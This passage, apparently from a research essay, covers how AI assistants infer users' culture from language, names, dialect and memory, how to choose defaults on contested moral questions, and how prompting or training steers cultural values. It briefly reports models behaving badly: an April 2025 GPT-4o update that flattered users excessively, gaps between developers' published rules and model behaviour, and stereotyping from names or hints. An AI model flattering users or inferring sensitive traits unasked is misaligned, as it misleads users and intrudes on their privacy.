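Knowing the user's city is enough for nearly all of these purposes. A detailed record of a family's movements would show whether the father goes to the mosque on Fridays and where his daughter spends her evenings. This would help the assistant very little, and anyone with access to the account could see it too.

### The language of a request

Every request is in some language, so using this signal requires no further disclosure. From it, the assistant can infer which language to answer in and which forms of address will sound natural. Research has been mostly discouraging about whether a model trained on text by a language's speakers also picks up their norms, so that it would answer a question in Malay, for example, roughly as a Malaysian might. The studies tested languages other than Malay.

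Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. A prompt in Danish, for example, asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people about an issue, without mentioning Denmark. A second model marked each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favour on each issue with the real share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Greater skill in a language went with a closer match to its speakers' values among Google's Gemma models, but there was no consistent relationship among OpenAI's models or the OLMo models from the research institute AI2.

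Noise in the models' answers explains part of this. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only the Gemma and OpenAI models, Rystrøm and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same model agreed with each other less than repeated samples of real people's answers did, especially outside English. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its closeness to local values better than its language skill did.

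Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, took survey questions about which actions are justifiable and put them to GPT-4o-mini in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The answers changed with the language, but this didn't remove the Western lean or reliably bring them closer to local opinion. The match also depended on the subject:

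- On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, and more strictly than people do.
- On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers stayed within a narrow range typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers differed more from country to country than people's answers do.

These details come from one small model from 2024, so they may not hold for current ones. Naming a country seems to work better than using its language. Durmus and colleagues found this in their survey experiments, as Weeber and colleagues point out, although naming a country also produced stereotypes.

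Language has a much stronger effect on which places a model writes about. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put 1,320 questions to eight models in 24 languages. The questions, on matters such as what values shape family life, named no country, and the prompt told the model to choose a place itself. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the references were to countries where the question's language is official. The share was 31% for English, 76% for Indonesian and 83% for Assamese, and it tended to be higher for languages with less text online.

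When the models referred to other countries, they mostly referred to Japan or the United States. Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and they tied for the remaining model. In English, the models referred to Japan more than once for every four questions. Tests of several open models in English suggest that this concentration on a few countries comes from later training, because the models' references were spread more evenly before it. For the models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the biggest change came with training on example answers.

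The 24 languages did not include Malay. If Malay works like Indonesian, the grandmother's question about wedding customs would usually get an answer about a country where Malay is official, but that could be Malaysia, Singapore or Brunei. Her granddaughter might ask the same question in English and get an answer about Japan. The language probably has a weaker effect in practice, because users don't normally ask a model to pick a place.

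The text in a language also reflects who was able to publish in it. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system, in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then read unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. In an example Tang gives from this research, ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

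Waight and colleagues trace the difference to training data. In a public collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was up to 24%. The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They couldn't inspect the data behind commercial models, so the explanation is likely but unproven for those models.

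The study found a similar pattern beyond China, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when answering in its language rather than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on current models. Every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and across 38 countries the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

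Text in a language can be a poor record of its speakers' opinions, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. Someone who writes to an assistant in Uyghur has not asked for a government's view of events. The language of a request should determine the language and manners of the assistant's reply, but not what it says about whether a country is a democracy, because that isn't a question of local manners.

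### Names and dialects

Assistants often know a user's name, which OpenAI found to be the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories, as Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *Presumed Cultural Identity*. To test what models do with a name, they combined 900 first names from 30 countries with questions about food, clothing and traditions, and had another model judge whether each reply favoured a particular culture. Replies favoured some cultures even without a name, so they subtracted that baseline.

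Names from Korea, Russia and India had the most consistent effect. When given a Korean or Russian name, one Llama model favoured the matching culture in roughly 40 to 50 more replies per hundred. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names often made replies less specific. Most individual names had little effect, but names mattered more when the question contained the word "tradition".

Many names are common in more than one country, but the models tended to favour one. They linked Mark and James to the United States far more often than to Canada. For Mohammed, 6.9% of replies leaned towards Morocco and 5.0% towards Egypt. Neither association would help the Melbourne father if that were his name. Pawar and colleagues also note that migrants and people from mixed families may have a name from one culture but live in another.

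People usually give their name for some ordinary purpose, such as signing an email. If the assistant infers their religion or ethnicity from the name, it creates sensitive information that they never provided and that may be false.

Dialect has the same problem, and people may find it harder to hide. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and plain labels as signs that a user was Black or White. The users asked for medical, salary and legal advice in situations where race should not affect the answer. For each prompt, the researchers recorded how much a cue changed the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2, and then correlated those changes. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of cue pointed to different races, but only 0.66 when different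 kinds of cue pointed to the same race. The models therefore reacted more to how the prompt conveyed race than to which race it conveyed.

African American dialect was the outlier, with an average correlation of just 0.49 with the other cues. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues attribute such differences partly to linguistic features that accompany a cue, so a model may be reacting to grammar without inferring anything about the writer. The study covered only the United States. Still, if the Melbourne father ends his sentences with the Malaysian *lah*, the assistant can reasonably infer that he'd like an informal reply, but should infer little else.

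### Remembered conversations and observed behaviour

Memory gives an assistant evidence that no single request contains. If the mother has asked three times for a halal butcher, those requests reveal more about her cooking than her nationality does. But memories get out of date, and anyone who borrows her phone adds to them.

Models also react to hints that users never meant as information. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black, or a child, changed the recommendations of all five small models tested. Hints that the user was White changed none of them significantly, possibly because the models'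 ordinary recommendations already suited a White user. When a conversation hinted at two traits, the combined change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes.

Telling the models to ignore demographics sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Suppressing a model's internal signal for a trait often worked better, but removing one trait's influence without affecting the others worked only for some models and traits. Yan and colleagues point out that users cannot see this kind of inference, dispute it or opt out of it.

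In a household, what an assistant infers from memory can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a daughter's phone shares its memory with the kitchen speaker, and the speaker suggests a restaurant for her and her boyfriend while her grandmother is listening. The grandmother learns about the boyfriend, though nobody decided to tell her.

An assistant can also watch what people do, which may reveal rules that nobody thinks to mention, such as waiting for the grandmother before eating. But it can be hard to tell a rule from a habit. In the debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomers that followed the group's rule best also copied more of its members' meaningless quirks than the other newcomers did. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the model's written description of the rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

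Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback for them. But the models kept copying even when a 200-word limit on replies left little room for quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half for the model that had been best at learning rules. Components that used information about which replies the group had punished copied somewhat less. This fits Bicchieri's account, since punishment shows what people expect of each other.

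In the Melbourne kitchen, the speaker might notice that the family never orders pork or mushrooms. The grandmother would be upset to find pork in the fridge, whereas the father just dislikes mushrooms. An assistant that only counted orders would treat the two alike, and might tell a guest that mushrooms are unwelcome. Observation also seriously intrudes on privacy, because the assistant has to collect information when nobody is asking it for anything. Some of that information will be about guests and children who never agreed to be observed.

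### Asking the user

Asking someone directly gets up-to-date information, but it takes their time, and an assistant that asks about everything isn't much use. Some questions also reveal an assumption. If the assistant asks a woman whether she is Muslim because she spoke Malay, she may be offended even if she is. Other people in the room can also affect the answer. If the assistant asks the grandson at dinner whether he would like bacon, he will probably say no.

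It helps to ask about the task instead of the person. "Is there anything you don't eat?" works for a Muslim, a vegetarian and someone with a nut allergy, and the answer is a rule the assistant can apply directly. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models be open about their assumptions so that users can correct them. For example, the assistant could say it has left the wine out of a recipe and offer to put it back.

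### A worked example: when to ask

Suppose the mother asks the assistant for a recipe for ragù, a meat sauce that often contains pork and wine. She hasn't said whether she keeps halal. The only evidence is that she writes in Malay and that last month she asked what time the Ramadan fast ended. The numbers below are invented.

Let $H$ mean that she keeps halal, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two signals. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by one ratio for each signal:

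$$\frac{P(H \mid s_1, s_2)}{P(\text{not } H \mid s_1, s_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(s_1 \mid H)}{P(s_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid H, s_1)}{P(s_2 \mid \text{not } H, s_1)}$$

1. Among the firm's customers in Australia, 10% keep halal, so the initial odds are 1 to 9.
2. Of the customers who keep halal, 18% write in Malay, compared with 1% of the others. The ratio is 18, so the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.
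3. Among customers who write in Malay, 60% of those who keep halal have asked about the fast, compared with 15% of the others. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

The third step compares her only with other people who write in Malay, because writing in Malay and asking about the fast are overlapping evidence. Perhaps only 3% of all customers who don't keep halal have asked about the fast. Using that figure would give a ratio of 20 and a probability of almost 98%, which is too high because it counts part of the same evidence twice.

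Next, the assistant needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Let one point be the bother of answering a short question about food. Leaving out the pork and wine when she wanted them costs 6 points, and including them when she keeps halal costs 18. If $p$ is the probability that she keeps halal, the assistant should ask only when even the better guess is expected to cost more than the question:

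$$\min\{\,6(1-p),\; 18p\,\} > 1$$

At 89%, the halal version has an expected loss of 6 × 1/9, or 0.67 points. This is less than 1, so the assistant should give her the halal version without asking. If the assistant knew only that she writes in Malay, the better guess would have an expected loss of 6 × 1/3, or 2 points, so it should ask.

Now suppose she asks her phone whether to leave her marriage. The assistant needs to estimate whether she wants advice that starts from her religion, rather than whether she keeps halal. Her cooking is weak evidence of that, since she is stricter about food than about nearly anything else. Suppose the probability is 60%. The mistakes are also far more serious. Pressing religious considerations on a woman who doesn't want them might keep her in a miserable or dangerous marriage, a loss of perhaps 500 points. Ignoring a faith that matters to her could lead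 her to a decision she regrets, a loss of perhaps 200. The question is also more personal, so asking it loses 5 points.

| | Ragù recipe | Leaving a marriage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly assuming that she follows the religious norm | 6 | 500 |
| Wrongly assuming that she doesn't | 18 | 200 |
| Asking | 1 | 5 |
| Probability on the signals available | 89% | 60% |
| Expected cost of the better guess | 0.67 | 120 |
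| Ask if the probability is between | 6% and 83% | 2.5% and 99% |
| Decision | Don't ask | Ask |

Even if the assistant carried over the 89% from the recipe, the better guess would lose about 56 points, so it should still ask. It would have to be 99% sure to give religious advice without asking, and no combination of language, name and location could justify that confidence. Even a correct guess about her faith wouldn't settle what to advise, because Islam permits divorce. The assistant would learn more by asking an open question, such as what matters most to her in this decision, than by asking whether she is religious. If she mentions being afraid of her husband, her safety comes first whatever her beliefs are.

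The rule compares only guessing and asking, so it is unreliable when both are bad. If she raises the subject with the kitchen speaker, her husband might overhear her answer to a follow-up question. Asking could then lose 300 points, and under the rule the speaker would guess. The speaker would do better to suggest that she continue the conversation on her phone.

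## Choosing the default when little is known

A default is what an assistant does when nobody has told it otherwise. Suppose the mother in Melbourne has just bought a new phone and types in English, "Should my mother move in with us?" Her mother, recently widowed, lives alone in Ipoh, Malaysia, and her mother-in-law already lives in the Melbourne house. The assistant knows nothing about her except that she is in Melbourne. It still has to reply, and the developer has to choose a default that will also apply to thousands of people with very different families.

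### Why every default favours somebody

An assistant that keeps quiet about disputed norms, presents both sides or declines to answer still affects a family's argument, so a developer can't stay out of the argument by making any of these the default.

If the daughter asks for a budget for moving out and the assistant writes one without mentioning her parents, it treats the move as her own decision, and her father would think it had left out the most important thing. If the assistant brings up her parents unasked, it treats their approval as relevant, and she may feel that it has taken their side.

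A balanced answer makes each position it includes seem more legitimate. If the grandson asks whether girls should go to university and the assistant gives equal space to both sides, the case against will look far more respectable than it does to anyone he knows. A balanced answer can also leave out options. If the assistant only weighs moving in against staying put, the widow's daughter may not think of renting her mother a flat nearby.

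A refusal tends to leave things as they are. The widow will stay alone in Ipoh unless somebody acts, so a refusal suits any relative who would rather not take her in. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec makes a similar point about politics, describing refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo.

Defaults do differ in how strongly they favour someone, and in how easily the user can notice and correct it.

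### Five answers to one question

| Default | What the mother might read | Whom it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One global answer | Separate homes protect everyone's independence | People who share the model's leanings |
| The local majority's answer | Most Australians would find her a place nearby | People with typical local views |
| A range of reasonable answers | Some people see this as a duty, some put their privacy first, and some look for a home nearby | People willing to weigh several views |
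| An answer drawn in proportion to local opinion | "Move her in" for three users in ten, "find her a place nearby" for the other seven | Nobody in particular, since chance decides |
| A question back | What worries you most about the idea? | People with the time and willingness to say more |

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give names to three ways in which a model can reflect people's differing values:

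- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public treats as acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when somebody specifies one.
- Distributional pluralism: over many replies, the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

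Of the options in the table, giving the range of answers is Overton pluralism, and drawing one answer at random is distributional pluralism. Steerable pluralism can't supply a default by itself, because somebody has to choose the perspective. The developer can base it on the user's location, which gives the local majority's answer, or the assistant can ask the user to choose.

A single global answer is simple to publish and test, but people disagree about where widows should live. A model trained towards the average of their ratings may recommend something that hardly anyone wants, such as having the mother stay for half of each year. Bao and colleagues warn that such a model may be "well-aligned to no one in particular". They cite research that found ChatGPT's cultural profile to be a hybrid that matches no real population, and they argue that averaging can favour individual autonomy over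 collectivist norms when family and career conflict. A global answer would probably also lean Western, as researchers have found that models' survey answers do.

The local majority has a good claim to set manners among strangers, but a much weaker one to decide who lives in this family's house. An assistant that always recommends the majority's choice can also change the opinion it is supposed to reflect. Suppose 70% of Australians would choose separate homes and 30% would have the mother move in (the numbers are invented). If a fifth of the people who ask do whatever the assistant recommends, and it always recommends separate homes, the share of askers choosing them rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%, and the next survey would show a larger majority.

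Drawing the answer at random, in proportion to opinion, avoids this drift because the people who follow the advice split 70 to 30 like everyone else. But it serves individuals worse, since the majority's answer matches the view of 70% of users and a drawn answer matches only 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²). If the mother asked twice, the two replies would contradict each other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Drawing therefore makes little sense as advice to one family, but it makes sense when someone wants a picture of a population, such as a novelist who asks how twenty neighbouring families would decide.

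If the assistant gives a range of views, the mother can recognize her own and meet one she hadn't considered. But a range takes longer to read, and even longer to hear from a kitchen speaker. Someone also has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition would admit a defence of slavery in a society that practised it, so a developer that uses this default also needs some other limit.

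Asking the user a question can uncover facts that would change the answer, such as a mother-in-law already living in the house. But the choice of question can also influence the decision. "Can you afford a bigger place?" makes it about money, and "Is she still able to look after herself?" suggests that a relative should move in only if she needs care. Developers may also have an incentive to train models not to ask. Bao and colleagues point out that many tests score a single reply, so a model that asks for missing information can look less helpful than one that answers fluently.

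To show what such tests miss, they wrote 91 prompts that involved missing information, conflicting goals or disagreement among the people affected, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 replies dealt properly with the difficulty, or 27.2% if partial successes count. Some failures looked acceptable, such as mainstream answers that merged positions people dispute. The prompts were artificial and deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

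For the mother's question, the best default seems to be to give a short range and then ask one open question. The range is useful to her even if she doesn't reply, and if she does, the assistant can tailor its answer to her.

### OpenAI's rule for moral questions

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains a default close to this, under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should usually describe the relevant laws and customs and how views differ between cultures, without taking a side. It should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery or genocide, are wrong. It should also answer plainly when no valid opposing view exists, as in OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

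In an example about Afghanistan that illustrates the tone, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people still use them. The recommended reply describes a traditional council of elders that settles disputes under Pashtunwali, the customary law of the Pashtun people. It explains that communities value jirgas for locally trusted decisions, especially where formal courts are hard to reach, and that critics object to some rulings that conflict with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model adds that modern courts should probably replace jirgas, calling it judgmental and disrespectful of the culture.

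OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that the rule may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

OpenAI wants the model to give each position space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but acceptance varies from place to place. If most Malaysians think a widow should live with her children and most Australians don't, this rule gives different answers to the mother's question in the two countries. An Overton-style default therefore still requires someone to choose which population's acceptance counts.

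The rule has probably changed a little since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, chiefly about teenagers and unsupported premises, without mentioning this rule. Newsroom America reported that the larger revision of October 2026 adjusted some defaults and added one on following relevant social norms. The 2025 version recommended flipping an imaginary coin when a user insisted that the model take a side. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If the mother now asks the assistant what it would do in her place, it can give her a real answer, which may depend on any leaning left over from training.

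Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude, which by default should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. This reticence mainly applies to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if some people won't like it.

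The companies differ more on what the model should tell people about itself. One reply that OpenAI recommended in 2025, to a question about affirmative action, begins by denying that the model has any opinion. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's approach is more useful to someone who wants to allow for the assistant's bias, because users who believe the model has no opinions have no reason to look for their influence.

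### Two disputes about what is contested

Both rules depend on deciding which questions are contested, and people disagree about that too. Published examples don't help much if their answers are obvious. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 revision have this problem and fail to show what the model should do in difficult cases.

The jirga example becomes difficult if the user, a student writing an essay, then asks whether it is wrong to give a young woman in marriage to end a feud. Cultural Property News' *Pashtunwali* explains that *badal*, one principle of the code, covers acts that restore a balance between groups, from revenge in a blood feud to the exchange of a bride to make peace with another clan. A defender of the custom might call the student's question a cultural one and add that the marriage could save several lives. A critic would call the practice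 a human rights violation that the model should condemn as plainly as it would condemn slavery.

OpenAI's rule favours the critic if the woman cannot refuse. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, and a 1956 United Nations convention on practices similar to slavery covers giving a woman in marriage for payment when she has no right to refuse. If she accepts the match freely, it is an arranged marriage, which many families value. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether she can freely say no when her refusal might restart the killing. The assistant should state plainly that forcing her is wrong, because staying neutral would treat her refusal as one consideration among many. It should then explain why her consent is hard to judge in these conditions.

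That verdict shouldn't extend to jirgas in general. Fazli, Maidin and Omoola describe jirga justice as swift, accessible and affordable. A 28-year-old woman from rural Kandahar told the World Justice Project, which studies the rule of law, that jirgas resolve divorces and disputes over women's inheritance, and step in when a husband's family beats his wife. Jirgas can protect women in some cases and fail them in others, so OpenAI's original example is still a sound answer to the original question, but it would be incomplete for a user deciding whether to take her own case to a jirga.

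In the second dispute, the nineteen-year-old asks her phone whether it's OK that she sleeps with her boyfriend. Many of her friends at university would say it obviously is, while her grandmother is sure it's a sin. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter, because some countries are divided on it, as Durmus and colleagues' figures for Russia showed.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec supports two different answers to the daughter's question. Under the rule for moral questions, she would get a survey of cultural perspectives. But in another example, a man asks whether it's OK that he likes reading erotica with his wife, and the Spec recommends replying that this is "perfectly okay" as long as it feels consensual and both are comfortable. OpenAI rejects a reply that tells him to consider how such interests fit his values, on the grounds that it is judgmental. Many religious people would object to the couple's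 reading, so OpenAI has treated a contested matter as settled, apparently because it is private and consensual. By the same reasoning, the assistant should answer yes to the daughter.

OpenAI has a fairly definite test for condemning something, namely whether it violates fundamental human rights. Its test for approving is whether a "valid" opposing perspective exists, and the daughter and her grandmother would disagree about what is valid. The assistant can avoid some of the difficulty by separating who may decide from what is right. It can tell the daughter that the relationship is lawful between consenting adults in Australia and that the decision is hers. It need not call the relationship morally good, and it should explain Islamic teaching accurately if she asks or has said that her faith matters to her. This answer still favours individual choice, which her grandmother may reject, but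 the consequences fall mainly on the daughter.

### Predictable defaults and flattering ones

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that developers should publish defaults even if models are good enough to judge each case. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where a right answer exists, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. A model also rarely knows the user's full situation. A written default lets people anticipate what the assistant will do without writing their own instructions, and tell a malfunction from a deliberate choice. OpenAI therefore allows cues from context to change a default about tone, but requires an explicit instruction to change the default of objectivity.

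Predictability also helps within families. Suppose a father and his daughter each ask whether grown children should live at home until they marry. If the assistant gives them the same range of views, neither can claim that it agrees with them, as both could if it had guessed what each wanted to hear.

However, a predictable default can be bad for a minority, and it will then repeat the same mistake for everyone in that group. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour, including an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI has since built Model Spec Evals, a set of tests intended to cover the whole Spec. It reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against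 newer rules.

People within a country differ so much that a user's nationality is weak evidence of her own view, so the assistant shouldn't default to the answer her group supposedly prefers. Suppose it correctly guesses from her mother's name that a user is Malaysian, and replies that a good daughter takes her mother in. She may have asked precisely because she doubts that answer and can't raise her doubts with her relatives.

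If most daughters in her circle privately dread the arrangement, giving them all the expected answer would make each more likely to misjudge the others, as the Oregon landlords did. According to Constantin, under OpenAI's revised Spec, the model should not say what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism.

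A fair objection is that an answer that ignores the user's likely background can be useless to her, and that a default that assumes everyone prizes independence also favors one group, the people whose views the model already resembles. The assistant can address this by letting a guess about the user's background affect which considerations it includes but not which conclusion it recommends. If the mother may be Muslim, the answer should include the religious duty to care for one's parents, along with the nearby flat and the possibility that caring for a parent doesn't require living with her.

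### Setting a default for each kind of norm

A request often involves several kinds of norm, so the developer should set a default for each kind instead of one for the whole reply.

1. Separate the parts of the request. A question about an elderly parent can involve local vocabulary, immigration law, a moral disagreement and somebody's private wishes.
2. For conventions, match the locality where people will read or use the result. A calendar in Melbourne puts the day before the month, and a letter to an uncle in Kuala Lumpur uses the forms of address that he expects. If a mistake would be costly, choose a form that works everywhere, such as "7 March" instead of "7/3" for a flight.
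3. For law, name the jurisdiction that the assistant is assuming, so that the user can correct it. The relevant place is usually where the act will have its effects, which may differ from where the user is sitting. When the father dictates a joke about a Malaysian politician for a chat group in Kuala Lumpur, the assistant should mention that Malaysian law may apply as well as Australian law.
4. For contested moral questions, show the range. Give two to four positions, each with the best reason for it and in terms that its supporters would accept, and include at least one that the user's presumed group wouldn't expect. If the reply gives some positions more space because more people hold them, it should state which population it has in mind.
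5. For choices that mainly affect the user's own life, help with the choice. Leave out the moral survey unless the user asks for one.
6. For violations of fundamental rights, give a plain verdict and then the context. If the verdict depends on a disputed fact, such as whether someone consented, name that fact.
7. Test the result by changing who seems to be asking. Send the same question with a Malay name, an Irish name and no name, and in more than one language. The examples may change, but the conclusion and the range of options should stay the same. Then ask from the other side, as the widow wondering whether to move in with her daughter.

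The procedure gives a reply of four or five sentences to the mother's question. The assistant writes that some people see living together as part of what children owe their parents, while others find that separate homes keep the relationship warmer. It suggests that a granny flat, the Australian term for a small separate home on a family's property, can be a compromise. It says it is assuming she lives in Australia, and that her mother may need a visa for a long stay if she lives overseas. Then it asks what her mother wants and who else lives in the house.

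## Steering a model towards the chosen norms

A developer that has chosen its default norms still has to get the model to follow them. Steering is any method that moves a model towards chosen norms. The easiest method is prompting, in which a developer, deployer or user adds an instruction to the request. A prompt affects only the conversations it appears in, and whoever wrote it can remove it. Further training changes the model itself, so it also affects people whose norms the developer didn't consider.

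### Four ways to bring in a country

Suppose the mother in Melbourne wants to turn down her cousin's wedding invitation in a way that fits Malaysian norms. She could write to the assistant in Malay, mention that she is from Malaysia, tell it to answer as a Malaysian, or ask how a Malaysian would take the refusal.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared the four approaches in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. Their measures use the model's ordinary answer $B$, given in English with no country mentioned; its answer $R$ to the new prompt; and the answers $H$ of people surveyed in that language and country. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1.

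- The gap before is $d(B,H)$.
- The gap after is $d(R,H)$.
- The improvement is the gap before minus the gap after. It is negative if the prompt moved the model away from the people surveyed.
- The shift is $d(R,B)$, which shows how much the answer changed in any direction.

If 70% of a country answers yes to a hypothetical yes-or-no question and the model ordinarily answers no, the gap is 0.7. A prompt that changes the model's answer to yes reduces the gap by 0.4, to 0.3. The gap can't fall any further because the model gives only one answer, so part of every remaining gap is disagreement within the country, which no prompt can remove.

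These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Framing | What the prompt adds | Gap before | Gap after | Improvement | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language only | Nothing, but the question is in the local language | 0.337 | 0.341 | −0.005 | 0.137 |
| User's country | "I am from Egypt" | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| Playing a person | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.193 |
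| Predicting a person | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.343 | 0.270 | 0.073 | 0.261 |

Asking for a prediction cut the gap by about a fifth, while stating the user's country cut it by only 2%. That statement did shift the model's answers, by 0.166 on average, but most of the shift brought them no closer to the answers of people in that country.

Prediction also worked best for Gemini (0.075) and Qwen (0.034), though Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts. Claude improved by 0.018 or 0.019 whichever way the prompt mentioned the country. Each model answered each version of a question only once, and rewording a prompt can change a model's answers, so a difference as small as 0.007 means little. The evidence is stronger that prediction works better than playing a person, as it did in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 11 for Qwen and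 7 for Claude.

A model built for a region was not easier to steer. When Wedgwood and colleagues prompted Jais, a small Arabic model, to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, its answers moved further from those of the people surveyed (−0.022). The answers of all four general models moved closer, by between 0.036 and 0.121.

### Should a model apply what it can predict?

GPT-5.4 evidently contains information about Egyptians' views that it doesn't use when a user says she is Egyptian. Whether this is a fault depends on what she asked. Every prompt in the experiment included an instruction to choose, if unsure, the option "that best matches your view". A user who says where she comes from and then asks for the model's view has given it no reason to adopt her compatriots' opinions. If it adopted them anyway, it would be wrong about three people in ten in the invented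 example. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adapt in this case.

The wedding invitation is different because the mother needs to know how somebody else will react. Her cousin may expect a reason, a phone call instead of a text, or a gift sent with a relative. If the assistant could predict this but doesn't because she only mentioned where she is from, she gets worse help. If she asks whether she ought to go, her cousin's expectations are one thing for her to weigh, and the assistant shouldn't assume she shares them.

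A deployer could instruct the assistant to predict how the recipient will take a message before drafting it, rather than telling the assistant to be Malaysian. The results for prediction make this promising, but they come from survey questions, and Malaysia was not one of the countries studied.

### The pull that remains after prompting

Naming a country improved the fit for most countries in the tests by Tao and colleagues, but a model can still be far from the country it is supposed to represent. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) examines how much of the original lean remains. It covers 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire, 11 countries, each paired with a language, and ten models, tested in late 2024 and April 2025. The researchers asked each question in the local language in three ways: with no perspective specified, from the perspective of "a human",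 and from the perspective of someone from the country, such as a Turkish person. They also asked for that national perspective in English. They repeated everything 12 times under different settings, which gave 332,640 answers.

Naming the culture improved the fit more than prompting in its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Even after prompting, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from American, European and Chinese companies behaved much alike, giving fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

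Those four countries are the closest of only 11, so a wider comparison might have produced a different list. The models' neutral answers might also help explain why Japan is among them, since an answer in the middle is never far from any other answer.

The effect of language is hard to isolate because the questions change in translation. The survey's English question is about "having casual sex", the German one is about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage. If a model condemns the Arabic version more strongly than the English one, the reason may simply be that the questions differ in meaning.

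### Training a model on its own answers

If prompting moves a model only part of the way, a developer can try further training, but it needs examples to train on, and these are scarce for many countries. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called CultureSPA in which the model makes its own:

1. Show the model 260 World Values Survey questions and have it write about 13,000 more on the same topics.
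2. Have it answer each new question once with no culture mentioned, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. Keep only the answers that changed when the prompt named a country. For Llama 3, a small model from Meta, this left 62,127 examples, a little over a quarter of the total.
4. Train the model on these examples, naming the country each time, so that one model learns all 18.

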